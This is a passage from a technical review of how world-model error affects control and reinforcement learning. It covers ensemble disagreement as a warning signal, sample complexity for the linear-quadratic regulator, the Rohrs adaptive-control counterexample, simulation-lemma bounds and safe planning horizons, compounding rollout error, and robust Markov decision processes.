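Ensemble disagreement is high where the model lacks data or cannot infer what is hidden. It can be low just before a crash, because a collision with an obstacle the robot has already tracked is easy to predict. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was −0.06 near moving obstacles and 0.11 over all states, so Wang's description of the signal as "anti-correlated with safety" fits the collision rates better than it fits these correlations. Disagreement also estimates only the size of the model error, *W*₂, while the robust stability test multiplies that size by the loop's sensitivity to the error, *T*.

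The claim that the penalty makes the robot less safe needs some caution. Wang reports a strong test for the difference between 34% and 14%, but none for the rise from 26% to 34%. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, the 95% interval for that rise would be about −1 to 17 percentage points. The penalty clearly failed to prevent collisions in this experiment, and it probably caused some.

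The successful signals also depend on the model more than their name, "world feedback", suggests. Wang calculates the lidar distances from the robot's predicted positions and a map of the obstacles as currently observed. The planner therefore still relies on the model's rollout, but it also gains information about obstacles that the disagreement penalty does not use. The collision network's result is harder to explain, because Wang lists only the robot's own position, motion and action as the network's inputs, although the obstacles start in new random places in every episode. Collision rates also do not measure whether the robot reached its goal, and Wang warns that too heavy a penalty can stop it from doing so.

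All the penalty results come from one two-dimensional navigation task, with an ensemble of three and a planner that considers only 50 candidates. Wang limits the conclusion to tasks with hidden variables and costs that change abruptly, and says lower prediction error does go with better planning in smoother tasks where the agent observes everything.

Wang recommends checking any warning signal against recorded outcomes before a planner uses it. One suitable measure is the probability that the signal is higher for a randomly chosen collision than for a randomly chosen safe moment, which is 0.5 for a useless signal. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.60, below Wang's threshold of 0.65, so it would have failed this check. A signal that passes can still fail later, because a planner that penalizes it may send the robot to places that are rare in the recordings.

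## What changes when the model and its error bound both come from data?

Wang's robot got its model and its warning signal from the same recordings, and the signal was a poor guide. For linear plants, researchers can prove how far a designer can trust an error bound that comes from data. Their test case is the linear-quadratic regulator with a plant that nobody has modelled yet:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t$$

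The state *x* has *n* variables, all measured. The command *u* has *p* variables, and *w* is random noise. The designer has chosen the cost weights but has to learn the matrices *A* and *B* by experiment.

### Coarse-ID control

*On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017) proposed coarse-ID control ("ID" stands for identification). The designer starts the plant from rest *N* times, each time giving it random commands for a few steps and recording the resulting states. Least squares then finds the matrices that best predict each state from the state and command before it.

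The designer also needs a bound on the error of these estimates. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\|\hat B - B\| \le 16\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\log(36/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here *B̂* is the estimate, the double bars denote the largest singular value, and σ*w* and σ*u* are the standard deviations of the noise and the random commands. The bound for *A* is similar, but replaces σ*u* with a measure of how much the commands and noise move the state in the direction they affect least. *A* and *B* contain *n*(*n* + *p*) unknown numbers, and the proof uses *n* measurements from each experiment, so the number of experiments must grow in proportion to *n* + *p*. Halving the error takes four times as many experiments.

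The constants are far too large for practical use. With three states, three commands, noise as strong as the commands and 95% confidence, the formula guarantees an error below 0.1 only after about 1.5 million experiments. Dean and colleagues therefore recommend the bootstrap in practice. A computer simulates the fitted model with fresh noise, fits new matrices to the simulated data and records how far they are from the first fit. After 2,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these distances serves as the error bound. In their tests, this bound was about twice the true error.

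The last step is to design a controller for every plant within the bound. Finding the exact worst case is intractable, so the method minimises an upper limit on it:

$$\text{cost on the real plant} \le \frac{\text{cost on the fitted model}}{1-\gamma}$$

The number γ bounds the gain around the loop through the model error. As in the small gain theorem, the loop is stable if γ is below 1. The resulting controller's cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most

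$$5\,(\varepsilon_A + \varepsilon_B \|K_\star\|)\,\Psi$$

where ε*A* and ε*B* are the error bounds, *K*⋆ is the best controller for the real plant, and Ψ is the gain from noise to state when that controller runs. The theorem applies only if this expression is at most 1. Together with the estimation bound, it makes the guaranteed loss proportional to √((*n* + *p*)/*N*).

Dean and colleagues point out that, in this result, heavily damped plants are easy to control but hard to learn because they hardly respond to the test commands. The opposite is true of unstable plants. The bound is also conservative, as is familiar from unstructured uncertainty, because it uses only the sizes of the errors in *A* and *B* and ignores that those errors stay the same from one step to the next.

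### When trusting the estimate goes wrong

The simplest alternative is certainty equivalence, which means designing the controller as if the estimated model were exactly right. Dean and colleagues compared it with the robust method on a simulated plant with three weakly coupled variables, each of which grows by about 1% per step if left alone. The objective weighted control effort a thousand times as heavily as deviations. After 60 experiments of six steps each, the designer had 360 observed transitions from which to estimate 18 numbers. Even so, certainty equivalence stabilised the plant in only about 80 of 100 trials, and the designer could not tell from the calculation that the other controllers would fail. With the robust method, the designer can tell when the uncertainty is too large because the calculation finds no solution.

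A version with one variable shows how this can happen. Suppose the plant is *x*ₜ₊₁ = 1.01*x*ₜ + *u*ₜ + *w*ₜ, the cost is 0.001*x*² + *u*², and only the 1.01 is unknown. The best controller sets *u* = −0.0425*x*, so deviations shrink by about 3% per step. Suppose the designer estimates the unknown coefficient from data as 0.95. The designer then concludes that deviations die out without control and, because the cost penalizes control effort much more than deviations, sets *u* = −0.0089*x*. In the real plant, each deviation then grows by 0.1% per step.

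A designer who knows the estimate may be off by 0.06 would design for the worst case, which here is the top of the range. The table compares the two designs when the estimate is too low or too high by exactly 0.06.

| Estimate of 1.01 | Stated error | Extra cost, certainty equivalence | Extra cost, worst-case design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 7% | 0% |
| 1.02 | 0.01 | 5% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 0.06 | Unstable | 0% |
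| 1.07 | 0.06 | 95% | 240% |

Certainty equivalence is slightly better on average with the small error, at about 6% against 9% for the cautious design. With the large error, the cautious design can perform poorly, but it always stabilises the plant.

If the controller sets *u* = −*kx* and the best choice is *k*⋆, the extra cost in this example, with noise of variance 1, is

$$1.044\,\frac{(k-k_\star)^2}{1-(1.01-k)^2}$$

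A small model error shifts *k* proportionally, and the cost rises with the square of that shift because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point. Halving a small error therefore cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. A larger error can be so damaging because the denominator approaches zero as the loop approaches instability.

Mania, Tu and Recht proved the general version in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019). If the errors in *A* and *B* are at most ε and ε is small enough, the bound on the loss is proportional to ε² for certainty equivalence and to ε for coarse-ID control. Since ε shrinks like 1/√*N*, the bound shrinks like 1/*N* for certainty equivalence and 1/√*N* for coarse-ID control. However, the guarantee for certainty equivalence requires a much smaller ε than the one for coarse-ID control.

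No single threshold for ε works for every plant. If the command's real effect is 0.01 and the estimate may be off by 0.01, the fitted model may show no effect, and an unstable plant would then appear uncontrollable. Mania and colleagues also extended the square law to plants with incomplete, noisy measurements. The extension is consistent with Doyle's counterexample, because the tolerated error depends on the plant and can be tiny.

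The difference between ε and ε² was partly due to a weakness in the earlier proof. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* that a robust design can also reach the 1/*N* rate. Their version minimises the largest gap between the controller's cost on a plant and the lowest possible cost on that plant. The upper bound on its loss can still be larger than the bound for certainty equivalence, by a factor of up to roughly the number of unknown parameters. They conjecture that robust control's actual loss is also larger, and their experiments support this.

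In return, the robust guarantee often starts to hold with far less data. The number of experiments that suffices for certainty equivalence grows with the tenth power of a measure of how hard the plant is to control. For robust design, the power can be as low as the fourth on favourable plants. Domain randomisation over the confidence set matches the rate of certainty equivalence, and in the experiments it needed more data than robust design but less than certainty equivalence before it worked well.

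Caution therefore helps when data are few or the plant is close to instability, but it can worsen performance once the model is good. A designer can also be cautious about stability alone. When Dean and colleagues required stability for every plant within the bound but otherwise minimised the cost on the fitted model, the controllers performed nearly ten times better than those that minimised an upper bound on the worst-case cost. They had no proof that this would hold in general.

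### The price of learning on the job

So far, the experiments have ended before the controller starts work. If the controller has to learn while running, researchers measure its regret, which is its total cost over *T* steps minus *T* times the average cost of the best linear controller. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, proved that the lowest achievable regret grows like

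$$\sqrt{p^2\,n\,T}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This ruled out an earlier conjecture that regret could grow as slowly as a power of log *T*.

Again, data recorded from a running control loop can hide model errors. Once a controller always follows the same rule, its data can't distinguish its plant from certain others, some of which need a different rule. Telling them apart requires deviating from the rule, which sacrifices some performance.

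A rough calculation gives the square root. Suppose the controller adds random noise of variance *s*² to its commands. Over *T* steps, the noise adds about *Ts*² to the total loss. It also reduces the model error to about 1/(*s*√*T*). By the square law, the loss from certainty equivalence is then about 1/(*s*²*T*) per step, or 1/*s*² in total. The sum *Ts*² + 1/*s*² is smallest when *s*² = 1/√*T*, and both terms then equal √*T*. If the loss were proportional to the error itself, the smallest total would grow as *T*^(2/3). After a million steps, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000.

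Certainty equivalence with added noise achieves the lowest possible growth, so more elaborate exploration would help little here. This is not true of reinforcement learning in general. If an agent sees a reward only after 20 correct choices in a row between two options, random actions succeed about once in a million attempts. In a linear plant, by contrast, the same matrices apply in every state, so the controller can learn them from any state.

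### A shrinking bound around the wrong model

When the plant is linear, a model fitted to small movements can also predict large ones. Dreamer 4's world model had no such advantage in Minecraft's Nether, where video of ordinary landscape helped it little. When the plant is nonlinear, the model's error can vary by region, so a controller that moves to a new region may no longer have data to support its error bound.

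The square law depends less on linearity, because any smooth cost is flat at an interior minimum. Fujinami and colleagues report that two other groups, Wagenmaker and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, extended the analysis of certainty equivalence to smooth nonlinear systems in 2024. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) proves that its design algorithm for domain randomisation keeps the loop stable at every step, but leaves nonlinear systems and finite-data guarantees to future work.

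A harder requirement to check is that the real plant has the assumed form. Suppose that half of each command takes effect immediately and the other half one step later:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.01\,x_t + 0.5\,u_t + 0.5\,u_{t-1} + w_t$$

The designer fits a model with no term for the previous command. With long recordings and random commands, least squares settles near 1.01*x* + 0.5*u*. The calculated error shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, so it does not reveal the missing term. The bootstrap does not reveal it either, because it simulates the fitted model, which has no delay.

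If control effort is only lightly penalized, the best controller for this model is about *u* = −2.02*x*, which should bring *x* to zero in one step. In the real plant it gives *x*ₜ₊₁ = −1.01*x*ₜ₋₁ plus noise, so the deviations alternate in sign and grow. A robust design from the same data fails in the same way, because its uncertainty set has shrunk around the wrong model. A designer could detect the delay by checking whether the prediction errors correlate with earlier commands, but only if they thought to look for it.

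### The Rohrs counterexample

Adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts its own gains while it runs, faced this problem in the 1980s. Theorists had recently proved that several adaptive controllers were stable for every plant of an assumed form. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of continuous-time adaptive control algorithms in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, showed what could happen if the form was slightly wrong. Their plant was

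$$\frac{2}{s+1}\cdot\frac{229}{s^2+30s+229}$$

The controller's designer assumed only the first factor, which has a time constant of one second. The second factor acts like two extra lags of about 0.07 seconds each.

The controller was supposed to make the plant respond like 3/(*s* + 3). In the assumed model, the right feedback gain for this is 1, and the loop is stable at every positive gain. With the real plant, the Routh test shows that the loop is stable only up to a gain of about 17, where it oscillates at 16.1 radians per second. A fixed gain of 1 would have been well within that limit.

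The danger came from the adjustment rule, which changes the feedback gain in proportion to the tracking error multiplied by the output. Suppose the target is constant and a small sine-wave disturbance keeps the output rippling around it. The output is the target plus the error, so the product is

$$\text{target}\times\text{error} + \text{error}^2$$

The square is never negative, so it keeps pushing the gain up. The controller also adjusts its response to the target, which makes the average error slightly negative. This cancels only half of the upward push if both adjustments run at the same speed. The gain therefore rises slowly while the output looks normal, until the gain passes the limit and the loop becomes unstable. Rohrs and colleagues produced instability in simulations with disturbances like this one, and also with a sine wave in the target.

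Engineers later added safeguards, such as capping the gain or pausing the adjustment when the error is no larger than the expected noise. But choosing a safe cap requires a bound on the part of the plant that the model leaves out, and ordinary operation at low gain reveals very little about that part.

### Limiting the number of mistakes

A different approach starts with a large uncertainty set and removes models as evidence arrives. *Online Robust Control of Nonlinear Systems with Large Uncertainty* (Ho, Le and colleagues, 2021) requires the designer to state a bounded range for each unknown parameter and a limit on the disturbances. At every step, the program discards all parameter values that could not have produced the observations so far. It then picks one of the remaining values and applies a controller designed to tolerate errors of up to ρ in that value.

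A mistake is any step at which the system violates its target, for instance by leaving a permitted range. Let *M* be the most mistakes the controller could make if it always knew the parameters to within ρ, and let *D* be the diameter of the original parameter set. The total number of mistakes, over an unlimited time, is at most

$$M\left(\frac{2\,c\,D}{\rho}+1\right)$$

The number *c* limits how far the program's choice of parameters can move during the run. The total distance is at most *cD*, so the run can be divided into a limited number of stretches in which the choice moves very little. In each stretch, the controller works as it would with a good enough estimate of the parameters, and makes at most *M* mistakes.

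If the remaining parameter values always form a convex set, the program can choose the set's Steiner point, a kind of central point, which gives *c* = *d*/2 for *d* parameters. The bound then grows in proportion to *d* if the other quantities stay the same. This case includes many robot arms, whose equations are linear in the unknown masses and friction coefficients. For sets that are not convex, as one would expect with neural network weights, the available bound grows exponentially with *d*.

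A finite number of mistakes may still include serious ones. Ho and colleagues work through a plant with one variable, *x*, which is supposed to stay between −1 and 1. If its growth factor can be anything from −2 to 2 and the command's effect anything from 1 to 2, the main part of their bound is about 140 mistakes, and the starting point and the noise add some more. Their separate bound on the state allows *x* to reach about 235, even from a start at zero, and this bound grows exponentially with the initial uncertainty. A real machine could hit a wall long before it stops making mistakes.

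In simulation, the method did much better than its worst case. Ho and colleagues had it swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart in 900 settings with different masses, lengths and friction, without restarting after a failure. It succeeded in 80% of them within 12 seconds, compared with 99% for a controller that knew the true parameters. Both succeeded in all of them within 50 seconds.

All of this depends on the true plant belonging to the original set. If the plant has an extra lag, the program may eventually rule out every parameter value, which at least shows the engineer that the assumptions were wrong. A generous limit on disturbances can hide the lag for a while. But the effect of a lag grows with the signals in the loop, so no fixed limit is certain to cover it.

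### A fast correction for a neural world model

Neural world models rarely have a parameter set small enough for such a search. In *World Models as Reference Trajectories for Rapid Motor Adaptation*, Brito and McNamee (2025) instead add a fast feedback loop around a trained model. Their system, Reflexive World Models, starts from TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a latent world model and a policy. They freeze both after training.

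At each step, the policy proposes an action, and the world model predicts the latent state that should follow. A small additional network adds a correction to the action. If the real next state differs from the prediction, the program adjusts this network so that later corrections bring the robot closer to what the model predicts, much as an adaptive controller makes a plant follow a reference. Ordinary training would instead change the model to match the robot.

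Brito and McNamee tested the system on simulated walking robots by changing the strength of the motors. When the motor strengths of a two-legged walker drifted continuously, the system earned an average reward of 361, compared with 312 for TD-MPC2 with full retraining and 233 for the original policy without adaptation. A million steps took 1.8 hours with the correction network, 16.5 hours with full retraining and 1.4 hours with no adaptation.

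Reflexive World Models also compares its agent with a TD-MPC2 agent trained in advance on randomly altered motors, a form of domain randomisation. While the motors were altered, the Reflexive World Models agent had a median score of 0.60 and the TD-MPC2 agent 0.36, on a scale based on the performance of an agent that did not adapt. With normal motors, the TD-MPC2 agent did better.

Brito and McNamee present a theorem that bounds the remaining error in terms of the model's accuracy, the size of the disturbance and the influence of the actions on the latent state. However, the proof does not work as published. The initial error dies out only if the factor 1 − ηα² + ηL² is below 1, where η is a positive step size, α is the smallest effect an action can have on the latent state and L is an upper limit on the largest effect. Since α cannot exceed L, the factor is never below 1. The theorem also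 assumes a known limit on the world model's error, which designers of learned models usually lack. The support for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

Those experiments changed each motor's strength by at most 50%, up or down. Within that range, a stronger command still pushes the joint the same way, so the frozen model gives the right direction for the correction, even if it gives the wrong size. An unmodelled delay, as in Rohrs's plant, can reverse that direction for fast movements, but Brito and McNamee did not test one. They leave changes in the robot's body, surroundings and sensors for future work.

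*AdaReP* (2026) also leaves the learned model unchanged, as well as the planner. It uses the mismatch between predicted and observed states or image features to decide when the agent should replan. This limits how long the agent follows a plan that has gone wrong, but the new plan comes from the same model.

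## How far ahead can an agent plan with a model of known error?

Each plan must cover some number of future steps, however often the agent replans. A longer plan accounts for more of the later rewards, but it also gives the model's errors more time to do damage. If designers know the size of the model's error, they can calculate a horizon within which the damage stays below a chosen limit.

### The simulation lemma

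The calculation rests on the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002. It compares a policy's value, meaning its expected discounted sum of rewards, in the real environment and in the model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that only the model's transition probabilities are wrong. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If two outcomes each have a 50% chance and the model predicts 51% and 49%, δ is 0.01. The effective horizon, *h*, is 1/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor. No policy's value can exceed *h*, because the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step is 1 + γ + γ² + … = *h*.

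Let *D* be the largest gap, at any state, between a policy's real value and its predicted value. Part of the gap comes from the next step, where the model sends a share δ of the probability to the wrong states. No state is worth more than *h* or less than 0, so this contributes at most γδ*h*. The rest comes from later steps. Even from the right next state, the predicted value may be off by *D*, which counts as γ*D* after discounting. Therefore

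$$D \le \gamma\delta h + \gamma D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\delta h}{1-\gamma} = \delta\,h(h-1)$$

The bound grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because the model can be wrong at every step and each error can affect every later reward. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.9 for a horizon of 10 steps and 99 for a horizon of 100.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this is far too pessimistic for large errors or long horizons. With δ = 0.05 and a horizon of 100, the formula gives 495, although no value can exceed 100. The derivation lets the model misplace another 5% of the probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all of it. Lobel and Parr instead tracked the probability on which the model and the environment still agree. At least a share 1 − δ of it survives each step, which leads to

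$$D \le \frac{\delta\,h(h-1)}{1+\delta(h-1)}$$

In the example, the bound is about 83. No smaller bound is possible, because one pair of environments reaches it exactly: a machine earns 1 at every step forever in the real environment, but in the model it has a probability δ of breaking down for good at each step. An agent that adopts the model's best policy loses at most twice this bound compared with the best real policy.

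### Ranking two policies the wrong way round

An agent uses its model to choose between policies, so errors in its value estimates do harm only if they change the choice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines two transition models as exploitable if some policy π is better than another policy π′ in one model and worse in the other. If one of the models is the real environment, an agent that optimises in the other may prefer the policy that is worse in reality.

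The paper's main theorem is that any pair of models is exploitable unless either model is trivial or the two are equivalent. A model is trivial if every policy has the same value in it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open subset, which means at least one policy together with all slight changes to its action probabilities.

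The proof can be pictured geometrically. At each policy, the gradient is an arrow pointing in the direction that raises the value fastest. Suppose the arrow for the real environment points east and the arrow for the model points northeast. A small step to the south-southeast then raises the real value and lowers the predicted one, so the policies before and after the step form a reversed pair. Such a step exists whenever the two arrows point in different directions, so there can be no reversals only if the arrows agree throughout the open subset. But a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to all policies. The environment and the model would then be equivalent, which the theorem excludes.

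Models that are not equivalent disagree about some pair of policies by definition. The theorem adds that they also disagree among nearly optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones, so the disagreement cannot be limited to policies that nobody would use. These reversals may be tiny, however. If the arrows are equally long and differ by one degree, no small step can move the two values in opposite directions by more than about 1% of what the best step of that length would gain.

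The theorem does not apply to a planner that chooses from a finite list of policies. Such a planner is safe if any two policies on the list that differ in real value differ by more than twice the model's largest error in value.

### The safe horizon

Since small reversals matter little, the paper introduces a tolerance ε. Two models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders and the difference in value is greater than ε in both models. For this to happen, the errors in the two policies' values must add up to more than 2ε, so at least one of them must exceed ε. Setting Lobel and Parr's bound equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the longest horizon at which such a reversal is impossible:

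$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With ε = 1, the largest reward the agent can earn in one step, this becomes *H* = 1 + 1/√δ. A model error of 0.01 allows the agent to plan 11 steps ahead, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101 steps. Dreamer 4's effective horizon of 333 steps would require an error of about 1 in 110,000.

The requirement is strict partly because the tolerance stays fixed at one step's reward while the total reward grows with the horizon. If a designer instead accepts reversals of up to 10% of the largest possible value, the safe horizon is 1 + 1/(9δ), which grows much faster as the model improves.

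| Model error δ | Safe horizon, ε = 1 | Safe horizon, ε = 10% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 112 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1,112 |

The paper shows that the formula is exact in the worst case, using an environment much like a machine with two buttons. Pressing either button earns 1 while the machine works, but one button has a 1% chance of breaking it permanently each time it is pressed. The agent's model swaps the two buttons, so it treats the harmful one as safe. With a horizon of 11 steps, the agent expects a value of 11 from the harmful button and gets 10. With a horizon of 101, it expects 101 and gets 50.5.

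The result covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and δ is the worst error over all of them. If the model is completely wrong about a single state, δ is 1 and the safe horizon for ε = 1 is two steps, even if the agent would never reach that state. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem. If a robot arm moves to exactly 30.0 centimetres and the model predicts exactly 30.1, the model is completely wrong by this measure because the predicted and actual outcomes are different, although it missed by only a millimetre.

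### Errors that fade and errors that grow

A control engineer would want to know what happens to that millimetre over the following steps. Take a system with one variable, in which the next state is *a* times the current one, and a model that adds an error of at most *e* at each step:

$$x' = ax + \text{error}$$

For *a* between 0 and 1, the gap between prediction and reality after *k* steps is at most

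$$e\,(1+a+a^2+\dots+a^{k-1}) = e\,\frac{1-a^k}{1-a} < \frac{e}{1-a}$$

The gap therefore stays below a fixed limit however long the rollout is. If *a* = 1, the worst-case gap grows by *e* at every step, and if *a* is greater than 1, it grows exponentially. The table shows the worst-case gap for *e* = 0.01.

| Steps | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 12 |
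| 100 | 0.05 | 1 | 1,378 |

Feedback can move a system from the last column to the first. If a plant's deviations grow by 10% per step without feedback, a controller that subtracts 0.3 times the current state reduces *a* from 1.1 to 0.8. With the same one-step error, a 100-step prediction is accurate for a policy that responds to the state at every step but useless for a fixed sequence of commands.

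The safe horizon does not account for this damping, because δ measures only the size of the error, while the ν-gap gives little weight to errors that feedback can correct. The guarantee must therefore also hold for environments like the two-button machine, where a single mistake does permanent damage.

The damped case requires that *e* not grow with the state. An error proportional to *x* changes *a* itself, so deviations may grow in the real system even though the model predicts they will fade.

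*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) proves a general version of the bound for latent states, which replaces *a* with the largest factor by which the model can stretch the distance between two latent states. This bound always holds, but it can be far larger than the actual error. For the matrix *A* from the beginning of this report, with both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, the factor is about 10.02. After five steps, the bound allows an error about 11,000 times the one-step error, but the accumulated error can't exceed about 42 times the one-step error over any number of steps.

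Some designers now try to limit how much a model enlarges its own errors. Zhang and colleagues kept the gain below 1 in the part of their latent model that all actions share. Planning with this model worked better than planning with a baseline, even though the baseline had smaller one-step errors. In the cube-moving task, some episodes failed after a plan that looked good in prediction turned out much worse when the agent carried it out. The share of such episodes fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, although the training method had also changed.

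Measurements show both patterns of growth. *SmallWorlds* (2025) tested four world models and found that the errors of MoSim, which predicts each state only from the one before, started fairly low but grew exponentially. The other three models' errors changed much less with rollout length. In a task with a spinning object, errors fell later in the rollout, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

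### Why theory and experience seem to disagree

Researchers who work with learned models often complain that errors compound badly, but the simulation lemma limits the growth to roughly the square of the horizon. Jiang (2024) points out in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that, as a share of the largest possible value, the error in the lemma grows only in proportion to the horizon. Almost no method that learns from single steps can do better, and popular model-free methods often do worse. Jiang therefore suspects that the problem lies in the one-step error itself, because most researchers minimise a different error from the one in the lemma.

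The lemma assumes that the model puts nearly the right probability on each next state. Most observations generated by such a model would be ones the real system could produce. In practice, many models predict a single next state, and training minimises its squared distance from the recorded one. A small distance does not guarantee that the predicted state is possible. Jiang cites 2017 work by Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels easily produced configurations that the real system could never reach, and the errors then often built up badly.

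Squared distance is a sensible measure when the value function is smooth, so that nearby states have similar values. If a difference of 1 in the state changes the value by at most *L*, a prediction error of *e* changes the value by at most *Le*. Linear control meets this condition because its value functions are quadratic. Damping also helps, since two nearby starting points soon lead to almost the same trajectory. The two-button machine's value function is not smooth, because a working machine and a broken one may look almost identical but have very different values.

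Jiang's version of the lemma also averages the error over the states the policy visits in the real environment, so mistakes about states the policy never visits do not add to the average. This makes the lemma much more useful for judging one policy. To compare many policies, a designer still needs data from the states each would visit.

### Predicting several steps at once

Another way to avoid compounding errors is to stop feeding predictions back into the model. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) proposed a model that takes a whole sequence of actions and directly predicts the result, but such a model can have many more parameters to learn.

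*Learning with Imperfect Models* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares applying a one-step model repeatedly with using a direct multi-step model to predict linear systems. If the model receives the full state, the one-step model is more accurate when both are trained on the same large amount of data. If part of the state is hidden, the multi-step model can be much more accurate, because extra data do not remove the one-step model's bias.

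An example from Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, shows where the bias comes from. The system has two variables:

$$x_1' = 0.9\,x_1 + x_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad x_2' = 0.9\,x_2 + \text{noise}$$

The model receives only a noisy measurement of *x*₁. Because *x*₂ keeps pushing *x*₁ in the same direction for a while, the measurement usually changes little from one step to the next, and the best one-step model predicts the next measurement by multiplying the current one by 0.99. Applied 20 times, this model predicts that 80% of the current measurement will remain. The best direct forecast 20 steps ahead is 37%, because by then the push from *x*₂ has mostly faded.

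The choice of model can also affect stability. In a similar system with a hidden variable, the researchers used each kind of model for model predictive control with a 20-step horizon, and only the direct multi-step model produced a stable loop. This is a numerical example, and they leave a general theory to future work. Their models also used only the latest measurement, whereas many world models keep a memory of earlier observations, from which they can recover some of the hidden state.

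Training a one-step model on long rollouts is a compromise between the two, and in the linear analysis its accuracy fell between theirs with and without hidden variables. But Jiang shows that a popular version, which compares only predicted and recorded rewards, can give a wrong model a lower error than the true one when the environment is random. Suppose the first step leads to room A or room C with equal probability. Going left gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in C, and going right does the reverse. A false model always leads to a room B where both choices give 1/2. Its average squared error is 1/4. The true model's error is 1/2, because its simulated room differs from the recorded one half the time. An agent that looks at the room before choosing can always get a reward of 1, but the false model predicts 1/2.

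### From short rollouts to adaptive ones

For several years, the usual remedy was to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts each imagined rollout from a state the agent has actually visited and runs the model for only a few steps. Many short rollouts can together cover a long task, so no single rollout has to predict all of it.

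"When to Trust Your Model" (Janner et al., 2019) analyzes two sources of error. Recorded data come from older policies, and running the model with the current policy reduces this mismatch, but every additional step adds model error. Under worst-case assumptions, the best rollout length was zero, which means not using the model at all. The researchers then measured how quickly the model's error rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, and found that it rose more slowly with more training data. When they used the measured errors in the analysis, short rollouts became worthwhile if the error was low enough. The measurements justified using the model, but they cannot guarantee its accuracy for untested policies.

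Janner (2020), in *Model-based reinforcement learning*, reports that MBPO matched the best model-free methods, often with a tenth of the data. The post also shows a 450-step rollout of a simulated robot whose regular motion gradually becomes unrecognisable.

Newer methods adjust rollout length to the situation. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modified MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt its rollouts accordingly. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) used much longer rollouts. Its agent, NEUBAY, learns from recordings alone, with rollouts that routinely last 64 to 512 steps and stop early if ensemble disagreement passes a threshold. NEUBAY uses disagreement only to estimate the model's error, not to warn of collisions, which it did poorly in Wang's experiment.

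Long rollouts helped NEUBAY because short ones rely heavily on the critic, which tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the data. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps and 13% after 200. Versions of NEUBAY with short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation. Across 33 datasets, the full method performed about as well as the leading cautious methods, and it set new records on seven.

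Researchers are making similar choices for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *WoVR* (2026) describes long rollouts in which the world model eventually showed a robot succeeding at a task it would have failed in reality. It therefore starts rollouts close to decisive moments, such as when the robot makes contact with an object, so that fewer errors build up beforehand. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer rollouts produced better policies over the range tested. The robot earned a reward only for completing the task, so it may have learned nothing from rollouts that stopped too early.

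*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews the remedies for compounding error and finds that several help but none eliminates it. It recommends judging a model by whether its errors stay bounded over the planning horizon, as well as by its one-step accuracy.

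## What takes the place of structured uncertainty in reinforcement learning?

The formula for the safe horizon describes the model's error by a single number, δ, which limits the size of the error but not its form. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer can be more specific by supplying a set of possible tables of transition probabilities, called an uncertainty set, instead of a single table. An imaginary adversary picks the table that is worst for the agent's policy, and the agent looks for the policy that does best under that choice.

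*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) dates the idea to 1973. It became practical when *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that the main results for ordinary decision processes carry over if the set has a property called rectangularity. In the simplest rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities for each state and action independently.

### The robust Bellman equation

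Let *v*(*s*) be the highest value that the agent can guarantee from state *s*. With such a rectangular set, it satisfies

$$v(s) = \max_a \; \min_{P_{s,a}} \; \sum_{s'} P_{s,a}(s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s') + \gamma\, v(s')\bigr]$$

Without the minimum, this is the Bellman equation, the standard tool for solving Markov decision processes. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with an estimated probability of 0.7, and otherwise to a state worth 2. Ignoring the reward and the discount, the action is worth 7.6. If the estimate may be off by 0.1, the adversary lowers the probability to 0.6, and the action is worth 6.8. The agent takes the action with the largest worst-case value.

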